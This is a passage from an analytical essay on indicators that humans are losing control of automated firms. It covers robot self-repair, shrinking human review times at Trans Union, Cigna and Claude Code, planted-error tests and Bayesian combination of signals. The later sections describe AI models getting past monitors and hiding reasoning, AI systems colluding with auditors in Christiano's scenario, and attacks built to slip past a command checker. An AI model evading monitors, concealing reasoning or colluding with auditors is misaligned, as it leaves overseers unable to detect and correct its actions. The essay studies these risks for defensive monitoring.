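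To double the stock of robots in two years, factories would have to install about 2.3 million in the first year, almost four times as many as in 2025. Doubling it in one year would take more than 5 million. IFR expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so a year with more than 2 million would far exceed its forecast. The count should also include new kinds of machine, such as self-driving excavators, because the largest increase might be in those.

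Even growth that fast would not prove that people had lost control. During the Second World War, American tank production at one point grew about 4.5-fold in a year, under government direction and with many human workers.

### Robots built and repaired without people

The share of robot production and repair done without people would be a more specific indicator than the total number of robots, because it would show whether robots could replace themselves.

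Human working time per robot is a practical measure of how much robot factories depend on people. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at its robot factory and eventually build 10,000 humanoids a year, or about 100 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. Ordinary economies of scale could therefore cut human labor per robot by three-quarters or more without making the factories independent of people. The last few hours matter most, so a monitor would need to know what people do in them and whether a robot could take over.

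Robotic arms already help make other robots, but final assembly is only part of the work. People may still machine the gears, install the production line and mine the metal. A monitor could choose a common robot, trace its most important parts back through their suppliers, and record the human hours at each stage. Manufacturers' payrolls and production records contain this information, though they may consider it a trade secret. The count would have to include remote operators, or a factory could appear automated while people in another country controlled its machines.

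Robots' dependence on people may show up in repair sooner than in production. Suppose that each robot breaks down on average once every 2,000 working hours and that only people can fix it. If the robots run day and night and the technicians stop coming, half of the robots will have broken down within about two months. If robots can do the repairs and make the spare parts, the technicians' absence will hardly matter. Companies already keep maintenance logs, so a regulator could ask them what fraction of repairs needed a person and how that fraction was changing.

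A stronger test would keep people out of a robot factory for a month and record every time somebody had to step in. The trial should include the suppliers of spare parts, because a factory with a large stockroom could pass a short test while still depending on people to supply the parts. The test would also need to check whether the owner could still shut the factory down, since a factory could run without people and remain under its owner's control.

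## How long humans take to review major corporate decisions

The owner of an automated factory may still be able to shut it down, but will have no reason to unless somebody examines its decisions closely enough to notice a problem. Review time, which is how long a person spends examining a proposed decision before approving or rejecting it, measures this attention more directly than the number of robots does. It could also give early warning, because people can stop examining decisions long before a bad one causes visible damage.

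Review time is the time people spend considering a proposal, not the elapsed time between its submission and the decision. If a proposal sits in an inbox for six weeks and then gets four minutes of attention, its review time is four minutes. The refusal rate is a related measure, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or substantially change.

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who can each spend six hours a day examining proposals. If they divide 40 proposals a day among themselves, they have 90 minutes for each. If AI agents start sending them 4,000 a day, they have 54 seconds for each. The company would need 1,000 reviewers to restore the 90 minutes.

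The time between a proposal's submission and its approval can rise even as the time people spend reviewing it falls. If 20,000 proposals are waiting and the team clears 4,000 a day, a new proposal waits five days for a 54-second review. An outsider who knew only that approval took a working week might wrongly assume that the team had deliberated carefully.

An average can also make oversight look worse than it is. The ten reviewers could give 3,960 routine proposals ten seconds each, which takes 11 hours, and spend the other 49 hours on the 40 largest. Each of the 40 would get more than 70 minutes, although the average would still be 54 seconds. A monitor should therefore ask separately for the review time of the largest decisions.

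A falling review time has several possible explanations. Better software may take reviewers straight to the clause that matters, the proposals may have become simpler, or the reviewers may be rubber-stamping. The refusal rate does not show which explanation is correct, because it is as ambiguous as the override rate.

### A two-hour meeting in 1980

Boards seldom record how long they spend on each decision, but courts can sometimes work it out. The best-known example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company.

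On September 13, 1980, Trans Union's chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, proposed that the investor Jay Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, or $690 million. Van Gorkom had based the price on what a buyer could finance, not on what the company was worth. The following Friday, he called a board meeting for noon the next day and told almost nobody what it was about.

Van Gorkom opened the meeting with a 20-minute talk. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study them. They approved the sale after about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

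The decision came one week after the first conversation with the buyer. The directors spent two hours reviewing the proposal and no time reviewing the contract. It is less clear whether the board changed anything. The directors later claimed to have reserved the right to accept a better offer, but this was not in the minutes.

Four of the five outside directors were chief executives, and the fifth had been dean of a business school. The price was about 48% above the last market price, so they might have thought the decision was easy. The trial judge found that they had informed themselves well enough. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Van Gorkom had not told them how he arrived at the price or that he had proposed it himself. It held them personally liable for gross negligence, according to the law review note *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business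 Judgment Rule*.

It took a lawsuit and more than four years for the court to establish when the directors received notice, how long they met, who spoke and which documents they had seen. Such lawsuits are now less likely to succeed. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* explains that the ruling sharply raised the price of directors' liability insurance, and that Delaware then let companies adopt charter clauses that remove damages for this kind of carelessness. Most companies now have such a clause, and Delaware judges would probably not impose liability on the same facts today. Shareholders therefore have less to gain from uncovering a hasty decision.

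### 1.2 seconds per claim

Insurance companies make many more decisions than boards do, and some keep count of them. In 2023, two news organizations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, published figures from internal records of the American health insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx software checks whether the insurer accepts a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

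In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and one doctor denied 121,000. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, which is about 100 doctors each working six hours every working day for those two months.

Cigna adopted PxDx, a list of rules, more than a decade before the ProPublica report, so the case predates today's AI agents. But it shows how a company can still have a qualified person sign every decision after that person has stopped making them. Cigna disputes this account. In Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, a spokesperson describes PxDx as a simple tool for paying doctors faster and says the press "grossly mischaracterized" it.

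The 300,000 denials are not evidence that the reviewers were strict, because the software had proposed them. A doctor could refuse a proposal only by paying the claim. The published figures do not include how often that happened, so they cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate.

Appeals give some evidence of how good the decisions were. Around 80% of the Cigna denials that customers appealed were overturned, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). But Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5% of PxDx denials. If both figures held for the same claims, appeals would reverse 4% of denials, and nobody would re-examine the 95% that patients didn't appeal. The error rate among those is probably lower than 80%, since patients with a strong case have more reason to appeal.

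Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and it argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the software. In March 2025, a federal judge rejected this argument (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also noted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

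At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling was not a finding that the doctors had worked that fast. The judge also dismissed several of the plaintiffs' other legal claims. In its reply, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law.

Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue the complaint about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer testified that PxDx denials come with a separate letter and that these three had not received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. They had sued without being able to find out how Cigna had reviewed their claims.

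Outsiders still lack a full account. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a court filing by both sides, states that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial is scheduled for November 2027, more than five years after the denials. Cigna's managers could see monthly counts of the PxDx cases each medical director had cleared, because the company sent the directors scorecards with those counts.

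### What people approve when AI agents ask

Some of the best current data on people reviewing AI's decisions comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For most of its history, it asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole jobs.

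The difference is consistent with the calculation for the ten reviewers. Users see a plan only occasionally, and it raises questions they care about, while permission requests can arrive hundreds of times a day. But most of the commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

The refusal rate also covers only the requests that people still see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If the least attentive users stop receiving requests, the refusal rate could rise while overall oversight declines.

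Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents a more favorable interpretation. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

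If that is right, review time per action could fall to almost zero while people remained in control. Results from Anthropic's staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Data from other companies' software that uses Claude is less reassuring. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude itself classified the records behind both figures, and the figures could understate oversight because Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff check the work later.

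In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated checks the default for many Claude Code users. A separate program now allows commands or blocks them if they are risky, though Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Many requests that people used to answer will no longer reach them. Anyone tracking approvals will have to treat the change as a break in the series, as with the Census Bureau's new wording for its question on AI use.

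### AI in the boardroom

Directors approving a merger face a very different task from programmers approving commands. A few companies have announced formal roles for AI at board level. A Hong Kong venture capital firm said in 2014 that it had given an algorithm a seat on its board, and in 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company appointed a non-voting AI observer. Counting such appointments is easy but reveals little about how boards decide.

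Directors' unannounced use of AI to summarize board papers could matter more than announced uses. Suppose a director receives 300 pages before a meeting and needs two minutes for each, or ten hours in total. If an AI system condenses them into five pages that take ten minutes to read, the director's review time drops by 98%, but the meeting's minutes don't show the change. With a good summary, the director may understand the proposal better than a colleague who skimmed all 300 pages. If the summary leaves out a serious risk, every director who relied on it will miss that risk.

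Directors have little legal reason to record whether AI wrote the reports they rely on. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and from carefully chosen experts. When a finance chief presents a report that AI wrote, the minutes will normally record that the board considered the finance chief's report.

Several kinds of record contain part of the information that a monitor would need.

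| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board minutes | The company | Length of the meeting, papers presented, votes | Time on each item, reading beforehand |
| Logs from the software that distributes board papers | The company and its supplier | When a director opened a document | Whether the director read it |
| Merger documents filed with the SEC | The public | Dates of meetings and offers | Time spent examining the papers |
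| Scorecards like Cigna's | The insurer | Cases per reviewer | Whether reviewers ever overrule the software |
| Logs of AI agents' requests | The AI company or the employer | Approvals, refusals, possibly seconds per request | Whether the person understood the request |

The merger documents are the easiest to obtain, because American companies that ask shareholders to approve a sale usually publish a history of the negotiations. Researchers could use these histories to track elapsed time over decades, but they would need data from the companies to measure how much of that time people spent on review.

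A regulator could ask a sample of large companies about their ten biggest decisions of the year: when the directors received the papers, how many pages there were, how long the board discussed each decision, and what it changed. The survey of high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would also cover whether AI had drafted the options or the recommendation. Directors might exaggerate how much they read, so the regulator would need to compare some answers with the software logs, although a document can be open without anyone reading it.

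### When checking becomes the scarce input

The pressure on review time may be economic. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model AI's progress using two costs that fall at different rates. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. As AI output becomes abundant, people's capacity to check it comes to limit how much of it is useful.

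For example, suppose that drafting a supply contract costs $100 and having a lawyer check it costs another $100. A competitor that skips the lawyer saves half the total. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $1, the total falls to $101, and skipping the lawyer saves 99% of it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu divide work into four zones according to these two costs.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
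|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products made things people can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. But the results of a decision to buy a competitor can take years to appear. Once AI can prepare such decisions cheaply, they could fall into the Runaway Risk Zone, where AI can do the work but people can't easily check it.

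According to the paper, arrangements that keep a "human in the loop" to approve AI's work are unstable for two main reasons. People learn to check work by first doing it themselves, so a company that automates its junior jobs also stops training its future reviewers. Senior experts also turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. As evidence for the first reason, the paper cites a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in August 2026, although the evidence on whether AI is responsible is mixed.

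Companies may also skip checks because other people bear much of the risk. Suppose 1 in 100 contracts has a hidden flaw that would cost $50,000, and the company would pay only $10,000 of that. A $200 check that always found the flaw would prevent an average loss of $500 per contract, but only $100 of that would be the company's. The company would save money by not checking, even though the check prevents more loss overall than it costs. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want companies to be liable for more of the harm their AI causes.

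*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. The paper sees more promise in tools that condense an agent's behavior into something an expert can review, simulated practice to train new experts, and AI systems that switch to cautious behavior when oversight weakens.

This is a theoretical argument, and its conclusion depends on how much oversight people can get from a limited amount of checking. The ten reviewers with 4,000 proposals could still spend more than an hour on each of the 40 largest, but this works only if something reliably identifies the proposals that need that time. If AI does the sorting, the reviewers depend on it to flag its own worst mistakes.

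### Planting errors for reviewers to find

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for rubber-stamping by planting errors. This test can help distinguish between possible explanations for falling review times.

| Why review time fell | Refusals of real proposals | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools | Steady or higher | Steady or higher |
| Simpler or better proposals | Lower | Steady |
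| Rubber-stamping | Lower | Lower |

Airports have long used tests of this kind. Software adds pictures of guns or bombs to X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reacts. Undercover testers also carry mock weapons through checkpoints, which tests the machines and procedures as well as the screener. In 2015, ABC News reported that such testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports.

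Anthropic ran a similar test before it changed Claude Code's default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They blocked about 17% when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. These results are consistent with rubber-stamping, which the 97% approval rate alone could not have established.

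The automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed six that a person caught, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the total to only 943. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. The testers were also working on an artificial project where they had little to lose, so people guarding their own company's data might do better.

The test also provides little evidence about shared blind spots, because the commands were plainly dangerous. The checker missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Neither figure covers mistakes that an AI agent and an AI checker would both treat as reasonable.

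A company's auditor could test the board's review by planting errors in the proposals it receives. A board makes too few decisions for the test to measure precisely how often it catches errors, but even a small test could expose a serious problem. A board that would catch half of all planted errors has only about a 3% chance of missing five in a row. One director could hold a sealed list of the errors so that no false proposal took effect. If directors read AI summaries, the errors should go into the original documents so that the test covers the summaries too.

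Choosing errors that resemble the real ones is harder. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI safety research, argues that training AI to win human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they are likely to miss. AI also makes mistakes that a person would not think of. For example, an agent testing whether another AI system is deceptive might give the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to that system. If the same is true of contracts and business plans, reviewers could catch nearly every error that a human tester invents and still miss most of the AI's own.

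Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish work with clear standards from work where even experts disagree about what is correct and human judgment is systematically flawed. A tester can put a wrong total into a merger proposal and know that the directors should find it, but can't be as sure that a strategy planted as a test is bad.

These tests can also miss an organization's failure to act on problems its reviewers have noticed. At Trans Union, Van Gorkom told his senior managers about the offer an hour before the board met, and nearly all of them opposed it. The chief financial officer thought the price was too low, but told the board only that it was at the low end of the fair range. A lawyer warned the directors that shareholders might sue them if they turned the offer down. The managers would probably have done well on a test of spotting questionable deals, but the board still approved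 this one.

Some Cigna executives wondered whether such fast denials were legal, and the company's lawyers approved them. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after a 2014 company presentation predicted that doing so would "create a negative customer experience" but save about $2.4 million a year.

A test that plants errors in corporate decisions should continue after a reviewer spots one, and record whether the reviewer reports it, whether anyone stops the decision, and how long that takes. If reviewers notice 80% of planted errors and report half of those, and managers act on half of the reports, the company stops only 20% of the flawed decisions. Training reviewers to notice every error would raise that to 25%.

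## Reading the indicators together

A surge in data-center electricity use, robot sales or payments between AI agents can have an innocent explanation, and so can a drop in review time. Several separate innocent explanations are less likely to apply at once, so weak indicators can give a stronger warning together than any of them gives alone. The combined warning is weaker if a single innocent cause could explain them all.

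### What a second signal adds

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 countries with many automated firms, people are losing control in 50, or 5%. A warning signal appears in 80% of those 50 countries and in 10% of the other 950, which makes 40 true alarms and 95 false ones. An analyst who sees the signal in one country should therefore raise the probability that people there are losing control from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%.

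If a second signal has the same rates and is independent of the first, so that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, it will appear in 32 of the 40 true cases but only 9 or 10 of the 95 false ones. When both signals appear, the probability of a true case is about 77%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and each signal multiplies the odds by 80%/10%, or 8:

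(1/19) × 8 × 8 = 64/19 ≈ 3.4, or about 77%

The result depends heavily on the starting probability.

| Probability before any signal | After one signal | After two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

Nobody knows the right starting probability or how often real indicators give false alarms, but in this example, halving the first signal's false alarms helps more than detecting every true case. If the signal appeared in every true case instead of 80% of them, the 30% probability would rise only to 34%. Halving its false alarms would raise it to 46%.

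If the first signal appears but the second does not, the probability drops to about 9%, because a missing signal is also evidence. A government that waited for both signals before acting would miss 36% of the true cases and get false alarms in 1% of the safe countries. If it acted on either signal, it would miss only 4% of the true cases, but false alarms would rise to 19% of the safe countries.

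### One boom can move many indicators

An AI investment boom puts more chips in data centers, pays for robots, gives firms AI agents that can trade with one another, and increases AI's share of GDP. This happens whether or not people stay in control, so if one indicator gives a false alarm in a country, others probably will too.

Suppose that in safe countries where the first signal has appeared, the boom behind it also triggers the second 80% of the time. In countries that are losing control, the second follows the first 90% of the time. The second signal then multiplies the odds by only 90%/80%, or 1.125, and the probability rises from 30% to 32% instead of 77%. Each signal could still appear in 80% of countries losing control and 10% of safe ones overall, so an analyst who tested them separately would not notice that the second adds little to the first.

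Adding more indicators of the same kind helps little. If *n* equally noisy indicators have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them removes only as much noise as this number of independent ones would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twelve indicators with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair provide only as much evidence as fewer than two independent indicators. In a slump, all the indicators could fall together, which would look like a drop in risk even at firms whose owners no longer knew how to run them.

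A test of whether people can still intervene would be more informative than another measure of automation. If electricity use is rising and reviewers are catching fewer planted errors, an AI boom directly explains only the rise in electricity use. It might also explain some of the missed errors, because reviewers would have more proposals to check, but a monitor could account for this by comparing companies that spend similar amounts on AI.

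### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) was an early attempt to read several economic indicators together. It examined the idea that progress in computing and AI will at some point make economic growth accelerate sharply. To put a date on this singularity, Nordhaus defined it as growth of more than 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's analysis, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace other inputs, such as labor, energy and materials. If it replaces them easily, growth rises, perhaps extremely fast. If not, better computers eventually stop mattering to the economy. He proposed seven tests and applied them to American data, and five were negative.

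The two positive tests were for a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. Capital's share of income had been growing by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once that share reaches 80%, which at the recent pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus cautioned that housing and measurement errors might account for much of the increase. Based on the information technology test, the singularity was more than a century away.

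The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise with 12 American data series. It drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether automation would raise or lower it. An automated economy would have far more machines, but each might also produce far more.

| Nordhaus's test | Result in 2015 | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
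| Spending shifts toward fast-improving industries | Negative | Not used |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Negative | Not used |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Negative | Dropped |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong, depending on the series |
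| Wage growth speeds up | Negative | Not used |

To rate a series, the Stanford researchers fit a trend to its history up to 2019. They then simulate how the series might have moved if the trend had flattened in 2010, and compare the latest year with the results. A value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong. On July 1, 2026, two series showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six showed none, and the researchers saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

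If nothing unusual were happening and the 12 series were independent, at least one would still show strong evidence 46% of the time, but six or more would show mild or strong evidence only about 2% of the time. The July result would be unusual under those assumptions, but the series overlap a great deal. Three measure output or productivity growth, three measure computing equipment or software, and two measure energy. Both strong ratings also went to series that were rising long before modern AI, because the method deliberately counts a persistent old trend as evidence. The only rating that changed between May and July was for real interest rates, which went from neutral to mild, and interest rates can rise for ordinary reasons such as government borrowing.

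One Stanford measure comes close to tracking production by machines for machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ultimately pays for capital instead of labor, counted across the whole supply chain. If an electronics company spends 30 cents of each dollar on wages, keeps 20 cents for its own capital and pays 50 cents to a supplier that splits the money equally between the two, the share is 45%. At 100%, machines could reproduce themselves without paid human work. The highest share for any American industry is flat and below its peak earlier this century, and the share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. This is fairly good evidence that no American industry is close to doing without workers.

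However, these tests measure growth, and people could lose control before growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not take off until the 19th century, so the conquered peoples would have had no warning from output statistics.

### Dashboards and an indicator matrix

The growth tracker is part of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which also follows AI adoption through surveys and employment through payroll records. The payroll records cover 25,000 American firms that employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Employment of young workers tends to be weaker where people hand whole tasks to AI, but shows no clear relationship with how much people use AI as a collaborator.

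That distinction could be useful for studying oversight, but the payroll sample would miss many automated firms. It includes only companies present for the full five years, so it leaves out any business that AI started during that time. The project's five core questions cover employment, growth, benefits to consumers, skills and how people use AI, but not who makes a firm's decisions or whether people could take back control of them.

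The website *Tracking AI Influence*, which is based on the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects measures of AI's influence over important functions of society, along with related news. It covers culture, government and companionship as well as the economy. This breadth is valuable because people could keep control of companies and lose it elsewhere. But AI's influence also grows when people use AI to get what they want, so the site would need measures of human control as well.

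In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) compile figures on AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-center electricity and employment forecasts. They keep the figures separate because a single index could hide differences between them. For example, an index might stay flat if robot sales slowed just as AI took over corporate decisions. They also distinguish between firms that merely use AI and firms that delegate economic decisions to it.

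Gondauri and Batiashvili conclude that the preconditions for an economy of AI agents are already visible, partly because several kinds of data are moving at once. This is weaker support than it seems, since an investment boom could raise nearly all of them. Because no global data exist, the paper does not measure delegation itself, whether outsiders can audit AI's actions or whether people can override them. These measures would best distinguish lost control from a boom.

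### Firms can move or hide what is measured

Once an indicator has consequences, some firms will avoid triggering it. A company could move its servers to a country that doesn't require reports, or split a data center into several businesses that each fall below the reporting limit. Fake blockchain payments, by contrast, make activity look higher than it is.

Hiding weakens a signal in two ways. If hiding makes the signal appear in 40% of true cases instead of 80%, seeing it raises the probability from 5% to 17% rather than 30%. Its absence also becomes less reassuring, lowering the probability from 5% to about 3% rather than about 1%. If the signal appears equally often in true and false cases, it carries no information.

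Comparing records from different organizations makes it harder for a company to hide computing capacity, because it would have to persuade its suppliers to misreport as well to keep the totals consistent. If chip sales imply that a country's AI servers need 10 gigawatts but utilities report supplying seven, the gap is worth investigating even if each record looks normal. The chips may be sitting in a warehouse, or a company may be running them on its own gas-fired power.

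### When AI produces and audits the data

Cross-checking works only if the records don't all pass through AI systems that make, or conceal, the same errors. In Christiano's story, people respond well to early failures, such as a factory that colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report despite having no revenue. They penalize AI systems for any fraud that comes to light, add sensors and audit the auditors. But each improvement trains the systems to avoid only the problems that somebody will eventually discover.

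Later, machines build the sensors too. Some AI auditors always find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a danger but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart can't tell what its machines are for, and the public pays less and less attention to the warnings. An alarm that sounds whether or not there is danger provides no evidence, so the probability stays at 5%.

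Recent research supports part of this account. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

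The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarizes the institute's findings that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. In simulations, they also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions than earlier models did. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though the paper relies on imperfect proxies for monitorability.

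This is evidence that AI overseers could become less dependable, an early step in Christiano's story, but not that AI systems are falsifying company accounts or meter readings. The institute tested individual models, often under instructions to evade oversight, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. People still run the utilities and statistical agencies that supply most economic data. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits, so it would be unwise to build a national warning system on them alone.

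*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterward. For economic data, the ability to investigate may matter most. An error in a year's accounts does limited damage if somebody can trace and correct it later. If the investigators depend on the same AI systems as the accountants, they may never find the error.

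Statistical agencies could protect themselves by keeping some measurements free of AI. Inspectors could read a random sample of electricity meters by hand, visit the firms, and compare what they find with the official records. If 1% of records were false, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only while people can recognize a false record, which is a good reason to start early.

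### A correct warning can come too late

An accurate warning is of little use if people can no longer afford to act on it. As a rough rule, a response is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

If losing control of the automated firms that supply a region's food and power would do $10 billion of damage, a $50 million inspection that prevented it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%. A $2 billion shutdown would be worthwhile only above 20%, so a single signal, which puts the probability at 30%, would justify it. If the region depended on the firms so heavily five years later that a shutdown would cost $9 billion, the threshold would rise to 90%, and even two independent signals, which put the probability at 77%, would not be enough. The case for a shutdown would then be weaker despite the stronger evidence, unless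 the potential damage had also grown.

A threshold therefore has to leave time to respond. Let *L* be the largest share of output that automated firms could supply before stopping them became too costly. If that share doubles every *D* years, statistics arrive *d* years late and a response takes *r* years, the published figure should trigger action when it reaches

L × 2^(−(d + r)/D)

With a limit of 20%, statistics that are a year late and a response that takes two years, the threshold for acting is 13% if the share doubles every five years and 2.5% if it doubles every year. A fixed threshold of 10% would leave enough time in the slower economy, but in the faster one the share would already be at the 20% limit when the 10% figure was published.

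### Where to set the thresholds

Stanford's percentiles are a reasonable way to tell whether a series is unusual, but not whether it is dangerous. Thresholds for human participation relate more directly to control. Moon and Boudreaux want the minimum human presence in decision-making groups to vary by field, depending on what makes decisions there legitimate and how easily people could reverse them. A regulator might therefore require more human votes at a company that runs a power grid than at one that sells posters. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could include the makeup of these groups in its measures of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

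To assess whether it could restore human decision-making, as Moon and Boudreaux also recommend, a company could hold a drill in which people make all the major decisions for a week. The results at an imaginary food distributor might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until people are making all the major decisions | 1 day | 4 days | Not within the week |
| Deliveries during the drill, compared with a normal week | 95% | 80% | 35% |
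| Instructions from people that the AI systems carry out correctly | 99% | 97% | 70% |

A regulator could set a minimum for each row, and seeing the decline in year 2 would give the company time to retrain its staff. The AI should keep doing routine work during the drill, because switching it off completely would measure how much the company depends on the AI instead of how well it can control it.

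Drills would have to be unannounced, because a company that knew the date might hire temporary experts for the week. A company could also pass by buying from automated competitors while its own managers struggled. Testing every food distributor in a region at the same time would prevent this, but it would cost more and could disrupt supplies.

Because drills are expensive, governments could use indicators of automation to choose which firms to drill, much as doctors use a cheap screening test to choose patients for a more accurate one. Suppose 90% of firms that have slipped out of control would fail a drill, but only 10% of other firms would. If one signal had put the probability that a firm was out of control at 30%, failing the drill would raise it to about 79%, and passing would lower it to about 5%. Governments could also tie licenses or limits on automated growth to the results, provided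 they set the rules before many people's livelihoods depended on the firms.
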